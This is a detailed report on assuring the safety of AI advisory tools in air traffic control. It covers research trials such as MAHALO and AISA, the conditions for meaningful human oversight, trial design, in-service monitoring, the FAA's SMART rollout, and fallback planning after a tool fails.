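Most of the warnings are right, but most go-arounds happen without a warning. The percentages also appear to come from few cases. They are consistent with a test set of 129 go-arounds, which would mean the 91% precision at six miles comes from 11 warnings, ten of them correct. With so few warnings, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 59%.

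Five tower controllers then worked through a simulated runway scenario with one arrival and one departure. The researchers scripted the predictions instead of running the model, to compare correct and incorrect warnings. Without a warning, the two aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles at nearly the same height, when they should have been three miles apart horizontally or 300 metres apart vertically. With a correct warning at four miles, the controller held the departing aircraft on the runway and sent the arriving one around early. The aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically, and the controller needed four actions instead of six. A warning at two miles made no difference, because the departing aircraft already had its take-off clearance.

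A false warning at four miles led the controller to order a go-around for an aircraft that would have landed. At six miles, a false warning wasted a gap for a departure. Beller and colleagues found that neither mistake reduced separation, although separation does not measure the other risks and extra work of an unnecessary go-around.

The researchers left out go-arounds that the tool fails to predict, assuming that controllers would respond to these as they would without the tool. Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since controllers who expect a warning may react more slowly when none comes. But a tool that misses four go-arounds out of five gives controllers little reason to stop watching. Only a trial that includes missed go-arounds can show which effect is stronger.

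Controllers told SafeOPS they could accept missed go-arounds if the predicted ones had 90% confidence, according to CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*. SafeOPS's *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* recommends showing only high-probability go-arounds and giving warnings earlier. These aims conflict, because at six miles the model catches only 8% of go-arounds. The same document estimates that overconfidence in the predictions is highly unlikely, but this estimate comes from a risk model, and Beller and colleagues did not examine human factors in their simulation.

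### AISA and shared situation awareness

The AISA project built software to monitor traffic alongside a controller. The software stores facts about each flight and the links between them in a database called a knowledge graph, and applies written rules to this data. It uses a learned model only for conflict detection.

Samardžić and colleagues compared this software with 20 licensed controllers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic provider. The simulated pilots sometimes disobeyed on purpose, for example by flying through the altitude they had been cleared to or by not starting a descent. A controller had 30 seconds to correct this before the researchers counted a lapse. They analysed 20 exercises chosen at random from 80.

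| Task | Occasions | Controller lapses | Software lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting when a pilot does not comply | 458 | 18 | 0 |
| Handing over aircraft on time | 307 | 4 | 0 |
| Marking a new flight as under control | 533 | 4 | 0 |
| Keeping flights out of restricted airspace | 120 | 1 | 0 |

The software earned its perfect scores on an easier task than the controller's. It receives each aircraft's actual and cleared altitude as data and only has to report a difference. The controller has to notice the difference while doing everything else, and then act on it. The software did make errors in conflict detection, which Samardžić and colleagues attribute to the learned model's inaccuracy.

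The controllers' 4% lapse rate for non-compliance may also be too low. The 458 occasions average 23 per exercise, far more than the few deviations the researchers planted, so the count probably includes many clearances that pilots obeyed. Controllers may have missed much more than 4% of the actual deviations. But the simulator lacked some of the alerts they normally rely on, which would have made deviations harder to spot.

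This comparison did not test people and software working as a team. CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* reports that controllers generally disliked hearing AISA's messages as recorded speech, because they expect only pilots to talk to them. Some also found the messages came too early. The SESAR Joint Undertaking concluded that a lot of work remained to integrate people and software.

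AISA's successor, AWARE, tracks controllers' gaze to infer what they intend to do, according to CORDIS. An assistant could then withhold alerts about problems that the controller appears to be handling already. But a controller can look straight at two aircraft without realising that their routes cross, so the assistant might not give a warning that the controller needs.

### Advice matched to a controller's own style

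An earlier project, MUFASA, tested whether controllers prefer advice that resembles their own solutions. Sixteen controllers received disguised replays of how they had previously solved the same conflicts. They accepted these replays more often than other solutions and responded to them faster. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports that nine trainees also accepted matching advice more often.

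Even so, controllers sometimes rejected their own solutions when they believed software had produced them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, ran simulations with 14 controllers to study three possible reasons: bias against the source, the way the display presents the advice, and inconsistency in how controllers solve problems. Rejection due to inconsistency would be reasonable, because a controller who turns the slower aircraft on Monday may prefer to turn the faster one on Thursday.

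MAHALO, a later European project, used learned models to test matched advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed the results of 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they responded to advice on two of the same conflicts, each repeated nine times with different combinations of advice and explanation.

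MAHALO tested three kinds of advice. "Group" advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. "Optimised" advice ignored controllers' preferences and used reinforcement learning to adjust a conventional conflict-solving method. "Personal" advice was meant to imitate each controller, but there was too little data to train those models properly, so the researchers built them from patterns in each person's solutions. MAHALO is therefore only weak evidence about learned personalisation.

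The results differed between the two countries. For the first conflict, Italian controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice, and rated it closer to what they would have done. Swedish controllers preferred personal and optimised advice to group advice for the first conflict, but preferred personal and group advice to optimised advice for the second. Most controllers had been inconsistent in the first session, which makes an accurate personal model hard to build.

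The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it was designed to keep the aircraft about seven miles apart and appeared 20 seconds into the exercise. In Sweden it was designed to keep them more than ten miles apart and appeared after about a minute and a half. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the advised one tended to respond better. In one Italian test, half of these controllers left the advised separation unchanged, while controllers with a different preference changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. This pattern is plausible but uncertain, because it comes from 84 comparisons between small groups. Eleven were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

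Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust the separation margin themselves. This would be simpler than modelling each person's whole style, and an assessor could set a minimum margin. But a tool that imitates a controller may repeat that controller's mistakes, and the controller has less reason to check advice that looks familiar. MAHALO was not designed to measure this drawback.

### Whether explanations help

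MAHALO showed its advice with three levels of explanation. The simplest display had only a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also included text saying how far apart the aircraft would pass. More explanation had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to respond slightly less favourably with it.

The explanations may still have worked. A controller who reads that the aircraft will pass 10.5 miles apart may reasonably decide that seven miles is enough and reduce the turn. A good explanation should lead controllers to accept more good advice and less bad advice, so average acceptance is a poor measure of an explanation's value. A trial has to include some wrong advice to measure that value properly.

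Two other European projects, TAPAS and ARTIMATION, worked on explanations. TAPAS covered conflict resolution and flow management. ARTIMATION tested a conflict-resolution tool with 10 experienced controllers and 11 students. Comparing the two groups is useful because students have less experience to help them recognise an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

Zou and colleagues distinguish engineering transparency from operational transparency, which gives controllers the information they need to follow the traffic and intervene. A heat map of a network's inputs might help an engineer find a fault, but a controller deciding on a turn needs to know which other aircraft the turn would affect and when it must end.

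### Unfamiliar sectors and newer trials

A controller can take months to qualify for a new sector. DLR is studying whether software could make staffing more flexible by helping controllers work in less familiar airspace. For *Flexible Air Traffic Controller Deployment with Artificial Intelligence Based Decision Support*, Meier, Finke and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on AI support for controllers, most of them about upper airspace. They found no research that directly addressed control towers, including the remote towers the project hoped to help.

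This is a literature review, so it does not show that controllers can work safely in unfamiliar sectors with such tools. The controllers who would depend most on the advice would also be the least able to notice when it is wrong, because they know the least about the sector. The project also considers tools that teach local procedures before a shift, which avoid some of this problem. According to the review, more transparent tools can increase trust and awareness but may also add mental effort and encourage complacency.

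In a newer trial, part of the European JARVIS project, eight controllers with more than ten years' experience separated simulated traffic over three days. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that one set-up offered only conflict detection and another added AI advice trained on real controllers' decisions. Comparing the two can separate the effect of the advice from the benefit of knowing about a conflict. But eight people are too few to show that mistakes are rare. If each received one bad heading and all eight rejected it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 31%.

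SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025) describes Sierra5, a tool for supervisors that scores the complexity of each sector under different ways of dividing the airspace. Controllers took part in exercises to calibrate the score and assess the tool. The consortium does not regard this use as safety-critical because tactical controllers will not use the tool, but a score that is too low could still lead a supervisor to choose a division that overloads one of them. A trial for supervisors should therefore include some scores that are wrong but believable.

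### Is human approval a real safeguard?

Regulators have good reasons to want a person to make the final decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Keeping the decision with a controller also makes it clear who is responsible. Controllers' associations see this as a reason to give controllers real authority, because their members answer for each clearance.

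Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, argue that deep-learning systems can behave unpredictably, while people can draw on common sense and wider knowledge. For example, a controller might refuse a reroute around turbulence because a pilot has just reported smooth air there. Controllers also seem to want to judge the advice for themselves. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, MAHALO's participants were reluctant to act on advice without inspecting it.

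The objection is that a controller with a few seconds and no independent information cannot really check the advice. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. Pham and colleagues support human authority but accept that controllers can come to rely too heavily on AI. EASA recognises much the same problem in its proposal on independently verified output, since a person can approve an output without verifying it.

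Human authority is still useful, although the objection is right about many individual decisions. A controller who can't check each heading may still notice over a week that the system gives bad advice on one route, and can report it. Gaube and colleagues call for several layers of oversight, including people who study results over longer periods and can have the system changed. This oversight can prevent later errors, but it can't stop a bad heading that is already on the controller's screen.

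Whether a controller can stop that one depends on a chain of steps. The controller has to see a sign of the error, finish checking before the advice takes effect, recognise that it is wrong, be able to refuse it and have something safe to do instead. This gives five conditions:

| Condition | Question for the provider | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the person see evidence of an error that does not come from the tool? | A supervisor has one traffic forecast and nothing to compare it with |
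| Time | Can they check and act before the advice takes effect? | A go-around warning arrives after the other aircraft has its take-off clearance |
| Competence | Would they recognise the error? | A controller is new to the sector |
| Authority | May they refuse, and does the screen let them? | MAHALO's Italian simulation had no reject button |
| Workable alternative | Is there a safe option without the advice? | The sector is too busy for anyone to run without the tool |

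All five conditions must be met, so a highly skilled controller with no time is no better protected than a novice. Whether they are met can also change during a shift. A heading adviser might meet all five with eight aircraft in the sector but fail the time condition with 16.

If a tool fails the test, the provider should not count human approval as protection against the tool's errors in the safety case. The provider can lower the traffic limit, add an independent conflict checker, or show that the tool is safe enough without the controller's check. Asking the controller to confirm a second time would not help, because it takes up time and gives them no new information.

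### A trial with wrong and missing advice

A trial of the heading adviser could use 24 controllers, all qualified for the sector and none involved in developing the tool. Each would work similar traffic with and without the adviser, in varying order, with new callsigns and timings so that they don't recognise a conflict. The first day with the adviser would include only good advice, because people are unlikely to become complacent about a tool they have just met. On the second day, the trial team would plant six events:

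| Planted event | Safe response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A heading that turns an aircraft towards a slow climber | Refuse it or choose another | Following bad advice |
| A real conflict with no alert or suggestion | Find it unaided | Missing what the tool omits |
| An old heading that is no longer safe | Notice that it is out of date | Checking before speaking |
| A heading for two aircraft that will pass safely | Wait | Acting unnecessarily |
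| A good but unusual heading | Accept it, or choose something equally safe | Unjustified rejection |
| An adviser that stops without warning | Notice, and keep the traffic separated | Situation awareness |

Controllers would know from their training that the adviser can be wrong, but not when it will be. Six problems in a day is far more than a good tool should produce, and people will become more suspicious after the first. The team can vary the order so that each event comes first for four controllers, then check whether those four handled it worse than the rest did. The conflicts that the adviser fails to report should be ones it missed in earlier tests, because invented ones may be easier to find.

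The team should measure whether the controller prevented the danger before a short-term alert, not just whether they clicked "accept". A controller who accepts a bad heading and corrects it ten seconds later has done better than one who rejects it and then turns the aircraft into other traffic. The trial should also record when each controller first looked at the other aircraft. Workload ratings should be collected after each exercise, because pausing an exercise to ask for them would give the controller extra time to think.

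The provider has to set the pass mark before seeing the results. In the conflict detector example, controllers had to find at least 60% of the conflicts the tool missed, or the service would get worse. If 17 of the 24 controllers find the missing conflict, that is 71%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 87%, so the true rate could be below 60%. At least 20 would have to find it for the whole interval to be above 60%. A provider who cannot recruit more controllers could plant several missing conflicts for each one, although repeated results from the same person provide less evidence than results from different people.

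Simulator trials may still make the tool look better than it is, because controllers tend to be more careful when they know researchers are watching. Trials also can't show what happens after controllers have received good advice for a year. Before the tool enters service, the provider should record how well each controller handles the exercises without it, then repeat the same test after six and 12 months. If scores fall, controllers will probably also find fewer of the conflicts the tool misses, and a tool that passed the original trial could drop below the 60% limit without any change to its software.

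## Introducing the tool and monitoring it in service

After the trials, a provider can run the tool in shadow operation, where it receives live data but nobody acts on its output. This tests the tool on real traffic without letting a bad suggestion affect any aircraft.

### Shadow operation

The heading adviser could run alongside a working sector from March to September, receiving the same radar and flight-plan data as the controllers, while a computer stores its suggestions without displaying them. Engineers would probably find faults that were absent from the simulator, such as a radar feed that pauses for 20 seconds each night. They would also learn how often the monitor for unfamiliar traffic withholds advice, and whether suggestions still arrive in time when the sector is full. A test that ran only from November to February would miss the summer thunderstorms, however many suggestions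 it recorded.

Controllers never see the advice during shadow operation, so the provider learns nothing about how they would use it. The provider also can't observe how the advice would have affected the traffic. If the tool suggests a left turn and the controller turns the aircraft right, engineers have to simulate the left turn from the recorded positions. The accuracy of that simulation is limited by the accuracy of its winds and climb rates.

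### Why agreement with controllers is weak evidence

If a supplier sums up a shadow period by how often the tool chose the same action as the controller, the figure can hide conflicts the tool failed to resolve. Suppose the controller waited in 920 of 1,000 recorded decisions and turned an aircraft to resolve a conflict in the other 80. A tool that never suggests anything would agree with the controller 92% of the time and leave all 80 conflicts unresolved. A tool that agrees 97% of the time could still be failing in 30 of the 80.

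Disagreements between the tool and the recorded decisions may also be harmless. Most conflicts have several safe solutions, and MAHALO's participants often solved the same conflict differently on different occasions. A controller may have acted on a pilot's request that the tool never received, or may have made a worse decision than the tool did.

A subtler problem is that traffic during the shadow period never reflects the tool's advice. If a suggestion would have put an aircraft two miles further north, the next radar update still shows the aircraft where the controller sent it. Each suggestion therefore starts from a situation that a competent controller has just put in order. In service, some situations would result from the tool's earlier advice, and small errors could build up into traffic unlike anything seen in that period.

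The provider will learn more by examining the disagreements than by counting them. Instructors could look at the recorded traffic with both headings, without knowing which came from the software, and judge whether each would ensure separation. Reviewing 200 disagreements at three minutes each would take ten hours. Instructors should also review some cases where the headings agreed, since both may have been wrong.

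### Moving from one stage to the next

The provider should decide what evidence each stage requires before the stage begins, for the same reason that it sets a trial's pass mark in advance. For the heading adviser, the plan might be:

| Stage | Who acts on the advice | Evidence needed to advance | Signs to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Nobody | Results from storms and the summer peak; no pattern of unsafe suggestions; late output is rare | An unsafe suggestion that engineers cannot explain; live data that differs from the training data |
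| Limited use | Trained volunteers in one sector, with at most eight aircraft | Controllers still catch planted errors in simulator exercises; workload is no higher | A controller follows a bad heading; short-term alerts increase; managers add traffic because the tool is running |
| Wider use | All trained controllers, with one sector added at a time | Each new sector completes its own shadow period | The same fault appears in two sectors; staff cannot keep up with reviewing the records |

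Limited use mostly reveals common faults. If the adviser makes 60 suggestions a day, it will make about 3,600 in two months. Even if none of them is bad, the true rate of bad suggestions could be as high as one in 1,200. The argument that rare failures are acceptable must still rest on the earlier tests and on safeguards such as the separate conflict checker.

Stopping a rollout should require less evidence than advancing it. If a sector normally has four short-term alerts a month, chance alone will produce seven or more in about one month out of nine. Seven alerts therefore don't prove that the adviser is causing harm, but a provider who waits for proof keeps the tool running while more alerts occur. Pausing the tool causes little disruption as long as controllers can still work without it.

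### What SMART recommends and who decides

The FAA's flow-management tool SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, is the clearest current example of a rapid rollout.

According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the software uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace limits. It predicts traffic flows and "potential conflicts" before flights depart. The FAA appears to mean flights competing for the same airspace or runway time, not aircraft about to lose separation. The agency hasn't said how much of SMART is learned models and how much is optimisation or fixed rules, so the system's record is not clear evidence about machine learning.

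SMART recommends schedules, routes and arrival order, according to an Ars Technica extract in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

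This gives several people a chance to reject bad advice, often with hours to spare, but their checks may not be independent. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic and controller staffing, in a single display. The FAA presents this as an improvement on separate screens and spreadsheets, and for everyday planning it probably is. But a manager who used separate systems could notice when two of them disagreed. If everyone now looks at the same display, three reviewers may approve the same wrong forecast.

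### From contract to national expansion

On 22 June 2026, the FAA announced its 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence, an American software company. The announcement, the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), covers two systems, although Pope (2026), in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*, describes the contract as one to build SMART. The other system, Flow Management Data and Services, will become the command centre's main system for balancing traffic against capacity, and SMART is an addition to it.

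| Date in 2026 | Announcement | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Two systems that will help prevent delays days, weeks or months ahead | None yet |
| 21 September | The first step in a national rollout | Advice for airspace around three Washington-area airports |
| Before the national expansion | Extension to the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami | Some advice outside Washington |
| 10 November | Expansion to all 22 en-route centres | 180 reroutes since launch, with no published count for each centre |

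In June, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke of beginning to develop the two platforms, while the company's chief executive called its technology "commercially proven". They could both be right if the company was adapting an existing product, but the adaptation would have needed its own testing. The Washington launch came 91 days after the contract announcement. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, called the launch "limited use" and reported that agency staff had to review every recommendation.

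The early descriptions of SMART's task don't quite match its reported use. Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* (2026) described a plan to start in high-level en-route airspace and expand as the FAA validated the process. In October, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that SMART would first help reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather, and would later help coordinate schedules and trajectories before departure. Yet the results the FAA published in November concern reroutes. Either the task grew within weeks or the earlier descriptions were imprecise. An assessor would need to know which, because tests of rescheduling do not show that the tool chooses good routes.

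The timing of the expansion is harder to defend. The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation, which would run until 20 December if it began at launch, but it announced national expansion after 50 days. It may have had good results by then, but it has not published the standard those results had to meet. Expanding early also makes the evaluation less informative, because no centres without SMART remain for comparison.

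### The FAA's case and the objections

The FAA argues that it and the airlines plan with different data, so they often discover problems only when aircraft are at the gate or already flying. A shared forecast could help them agree on better routes and departure times while plans can still change. The trade group Airlines for America supported the programme when the FAA announced the contract. Better planning could also improve safety by reducing the number of overloaded sectors, although the FAA has not published results on that.

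Duffy has called SMART "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. On 13 November, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. Radar data became inconsistent while over 3,500 aircraft were in the air. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Duffy as saying there was "no possible way" that SMART had affected the outage, because it is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar data for controllers.

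The investigation was still open, but without a connection, a crash in SMART can't freeze a controller's display, which is a good reason to doubt that SMART caused the outage. The lack of a connection does less to address the main worry about planning tools, which is that a bad plan can overload a sector if managers accept it.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, says the FAA did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). If so, the FAA may have missed problems that local staff would have recognised, such as a reroute that saves fuel but gives the next sector a difficult crossing. Following EASA's advice to involve users from planning through to approval would have addressed this. The complaint doesn't show that the software is faulty.

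More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA in October to pause SMART. They said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff to use it. Ryan points out that the FAA did not answer their questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion. House Democrats have since taken the matter to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics think the money will not solve air traffic control's bigger problems, an objection more about priorities than about the tool's safety.

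The effect of scale has received too little attention. A wrong storm forecast around Washington might overload one or two sectors. With all 22 centres using SMART, the same error could send flights from several regions towards the same gap, even if each local manager saw only a reasonable reroute for a few aircraft.

### What safety evidence is public

The FAA says that SMART has helped reroute 180 flights since launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That adds up to 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons, from fewer than four flights a day. These figures measure efficiency and don't include how many recommendations staff rejected, whether the reroutes made other flights take longer, or how they changed the load on any sector.

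The sample of 180 reroutes is also small. Even if all of them were harmless, which the FAA has not claimed, the true rate of harmful reroutes could be as high as one in 60. According to Slashdot, the agency also gave the press an example of a shorter route for a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth but did not identify the flight.

No safety assessment of SMART, forecast error rate, or result from a trial in which it gave wrong advice appears to be public. The FAA may have such evidence, since agencies often keep safety documents internal. No public report links SMART to a loss of separation. Outsiders therefore have good reason to think that SMART's role limits how much harm it can do quickly, but little basis for judging how well it performs that role.

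Alaska Airlines, one of Air Space Intelligence's customers, has used its Flyways software to help plan routes since 2021. This is useful evidence that dispatchers can work with such advice and that it can save fuel. But a dispatcher chooses routes for one airline, and the FAA still decides whether the airspace can handle them. When the FAA uses similar software to plan for everyone, there is no longer a separate organization checking the routes. A route that saves Alaska ten minutes may save no time, or may overload a sector, when five other airlines get the same recommendation.

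### Monitoring the tool in service

The provider needs several kinds of record, because each can mislead when used alone.

| What to record | Example for the heading adviser | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Age of each radar update; missing flight plans | Data can arrive on time and still be wrong |
| Error by traffic type | Predicted and actual passing distance for catching-up aircraft | Controllers often intervene before the outcome is clear |
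| Accepted and rejected advice | Each decision, with a reason for rejection | High acceptance may come from good advice or careless checking |
| Controller workload | Clearances, radio time and controllers' own ratings | Managers may have added traffic since the tool arrived |
| Near misses | Losses of separation and short-term alerts | They are too rare to reveal a small change |
| Time in fallback | Hours without the tool, and the traffic at the time | A low average can hide repeated failures in storms |

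Acceptance rates are especially easy to misread. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suggested headings are bad. Careful controllers might accept 97% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, for an overall rate of 95.3%. Controllers who barely check might accept 95% of both. The overall rates are almost identical, but the careful controllers follow two bad headings and the others follow 19. The provider therefore has to identify the bad suggestions separately, using a conflict checker or a later review, and count how many of them the controllers accepted.

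Time in fallback needs the same care, because a low overall figure can hide failures concentrated in storms. If storms account for 4% of hours and the adviser is unavailable for 2% of hours, all of them during storms, controllers lose the tool for half of all stormy hours.

For SMART, the equivalent records would compare forecast and actual traffic in each sector, including the sectors that receive rerouted flights. They should also show how often each facility rejects SMART's advice. If one centre rejects far more advice than its neighbours, its managers may be unusually suspicious, or they may have found a fault in how the software represents their airspace.

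### How a model becomes outdated

A model's accuracy can fall in service even if the model hasn't changed, a problem known as performance drift. A new route may create a crossing where the training data had none. A new aircraft type may climb differently from any older type, or a neighbouring centre may start handing over arrivals at 28,000 feet instead of 32,000. Providers usually know about such changes in advance, because airspace updates follow a published 28-day cycle. They can test the model on simulated traffic before the change and restrict its use if the results are poor.

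Slow changes come without such notice. Suppose the adviser makes 200 suggestions a week and the conflict checker rejects an average of four. An alarm set at 12 rejections in a week would catch a sudden fault, but if the average rose only to six, the expected wait for the alarm would be almost a year. Over 13 weeks, however, total rejections would rise from about 52 to 78, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The provider needs to run both the weekly and the 13-week check for each type of traffic.

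A tool that suggests headings to controllers can distort its own training data. If controllers usually accept its suggestion to turn the slower aircraft, and the supplier retrains the model on their clearances, the model will become more likely to suggest that turn. Its suggestions will then match controllers' decisions more often, even if the advice has not improved.

To limit this effect, the provider can mark every clearance that a controller issued while the tool's advice was on the screen, and schedule some shifts without the tool, which also keeps controllers in practice. SMART could have a similar effect on airlines. If it keeps recommending a quiet route, airlines may start filing flight plans along that route and make it busy.

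### Retraining and updates

Retraining produces a new model, even if the software around it stays the same. Before using it, the provider should run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. An average is not enough, because it can improve even when the new model fails cases that the old one handled. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 5,000 stored cases and the new one fails 30. The new version may have fixed 35 failures and introduced 15. If all 15 involve one aircraft catching up with another, the update makes a sector with long streams of traffic more dangerous.

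New failures are also harder for controllers to catch than old ones. Controllers learn where a tool is unreliable, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. The provider should tell controllers what has changed and, at least when the updated tool makes a different type of error, repeat some of the trials that used wrong advice. The test library should include every failure found in service, along with variations that the supplier has not seen.

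Version control means keeping a record of which software and data were running at any time. For a learned tool, one version label should cover the model, its conversion tables, alert limits, airspace data and display, so that changing any of them creates a new version. The new version can run in shadow beside the old one before it goes live in a single sector. The old version should be ready to be restored if it is still compatible with the airspace data.

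The November ground stop did not involve SMART, but it is a warning about updating many sites together. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers, while CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cited sources who said a network update had led to a reboot, a crash and the outage. The two accounts are compatible. If the sources are right, a routine change to supporting equipment disrupted flights nationwide, and careful testing of the software controllers see would not have prevented it.

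### Records for investigators

After a loss of separation, investigators need to reconstruct what the tool displayed and what the controller could have known. The provider should store the inputs as they arrived, the version label, the output, any warnings, and the times when advice appeared and disappeared. Later corrections to the data belong in a separate file, because the controller did not have them. The computers' clocks must also match. If they differ by 15 seconds, a controller who followed a bad suggestion may appear to have acted before it was on the screen.

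The record should also show when the tool gave no advice, since a controller may have relied on it to reveal a conflict. For SMART, investigators would need the original forecast and any changes made by the specialists, command centre or local managers. Without these, they could not tell whether the software or one of its reviewers caused a sector to be overloaded. Managers should not use these records to discipline controllers just for rejecting advice, because controllers will then accept more of it and the provider will lose one of its better signs that the tool is wrong.

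### When to renew approval

In Europe, a retrained model counts as a change that the provider has to assess. The provider and regulator can agree beforehand how much evidence each kind of change needs. Correcting a label on the display might need only a short review. New training data requires regression tests and another shadow period, and a higher traffic limit requires new trials with controllers.

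A new task needs a new safety case even if the model does not change. If SMART moved from rescheduling cancelled flights to coordinating routes across the country, its advice would affect different people and its errors could spread further. The FAA would need to analyse those effects before the change, because months of successful rescheduling would provide little evidence about them.

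## Falling back and restoring service after a failure

A provider may have to withdraw a tool in the middle of a busy shift because it has stopped working or someone has found that its advice is wrong. Aircraft then keep arriving at the rate managers allowed while the tool was working. Controllers need a safe way to handle them, and engineers need to restore the tool without the fault.

### The steps and who takes them

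This plan is for the heading adviser. The times are illustrative, and a provider would have to show in drills that its staff can meet them.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Engineer, or a controller who doubts the advice | Confirm the alarm or report | 10 seconds if the tool stops; unpredictable if it is wrong |
| Tell users | Supervisor | Warn controllers, neighbouring sectors and the flow manager | 1 minute |
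| Stop relying on the output | Tactical controller | Clear every suggestion from the screen | 1 minute |
| Stabilise current traffic | Tactical and planning controllers | Recheck aircraft on suggested headings; give clearances that stay safe if nothing follows | 5 minutes |
| Reduce incoming traffic | Flow manager | Request limits on departures and reroute flights | Request in 5 minutes, effect in 40 |
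| Diagnose | Engineer | Save the records, set suspect data aside, call the supplier | Supplier called within 30 minutes |
| Restore a known version | Engineer | Load a model and data that passed their tests together | No fixed limit |
| Check it | Engineer, then supervisor | Run stored cases, then live data with the display off | At least 30 minutes |
| Return in stages | Supervisor and flow manager | Raise the traffic limit one step at a time | At least 40 minutes a step |

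The flow manager should request limits on traffic while controllers are still rechecking aircraft, without waiting for a diagnosis, because the limits are slow to take effect. If the fault turns out to be trivial, the limits will have caused some unnecessary delay. Restoration has no time limit because a deadline would encourage engineers to skip the checks.

A response-time alarm like EUROCONTROL's will detect a tool that has stopped, but a tool that gives wrong advice may run for days before monitoring reveals a pattern. Controllers then have to recheck every aircraft still flying a heading the tool suggested, because nobody can be sure when the fault began.

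### How much traffic to admit

Suppose a sector can handle 36 flights an hour unaided and 45 with the tool. The tool fails when 44 an hour are arriving, and restrictions take 40 minutes to work. The number of flights above unaided capacity that enter in that time is:

excess = (44 − 36) × 40/60 = 5.3

Five extra flights in 40 minutes overload the controller from the first minute. If each flight spends 15 minutes in the sector, 44 flights an hour means 11 aircraft there at once, while 36 an hour means nine. The controller therefore has two aircraft too many while also rechecking the tool's earlier advice. If the controller falls behind and has to delay aircraft inside the sector, the number there rises further.

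Let A be the hourly rate that managers admit with the tool, U the unaided capacity and T the minutes before restrictions take effect. Let B be the number of extra flights that trials have shown controllers can absorb in that time. The sector stays within its limits if:

(A − U) × T/60 ≤ B, or A ≤ U + 60B/T

Traffic admitted with the tool must be light enough for controllers to manage without it until restrictions take effect. The limit here is 36 flights an hour if controllers can absorb no extra flights, and 39 if they can absorb two. Even if they can absorb two, admitting 44 an hour would require restrictions that take effect within 15 minutes.

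This rule limits the sector to 39 flights an hour, so the tool adds three flights to its capacity instead of nine, which may weaken the case for buying it. A provider could recover some of the difference by keeping a rested team ready to split the sector within 15 minutes. A separate conflict checker might also help, provided it keeps running when a fault stops the adviser. If controllers can handle 41 flights an hour with the checker alone, the limit rises to 44.

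The provider has to base U and T on conditions on bad days. A storm that cuts unaided capacity to 28 would raise the excess to almost 11 flights, and storms are also when the adviser is most likely to withhold its advice. T can be much longer than 40 minutes for some flights. As NATS explains in its investigation of a 2023 failure, British flow restrictions apply only to departures from a region of 44 European states, so they can't stop an aircraft already in the air or one leaving New York.

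### Comparing fallbacks

| Fallback | When it is useful | When it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Last valid plan | Traffic still matches the forecast behind it | A position exceeds its limit, or nobody knows which plans the fault affected |
| Simpler calculation | Its inputs are sound | It uses the same faulty data, or its errors are too large for the traffic |
| Fixed sector plan | Demand is close to what planners assumed | A storm or closure pushes traffic into one sector |
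| Manual control | Traffic is within unaided capacity and staff are in practice | Arrivals exceed that capacity, or typing and phone calls take up controllers' time |
| Reduced traffic | Staff can cope until it takes effect | Too many aircraft are already on their way, or diverted flights overload a neighbour |

Reusing the last valid plan takes no work, but an old heading is useless within a minute because the aircraft will have moved several miles. A sector plan lasts longer, but it can become unsafe without looking any different on the screen. In the earlier four-sector example, keeping the old plan after the storm would leave the controller of C and D three flights over the limit. The supervisor can detect such an overload by recounting the flights every ten minutes, and should abandon the plan before any position reaches its limit.

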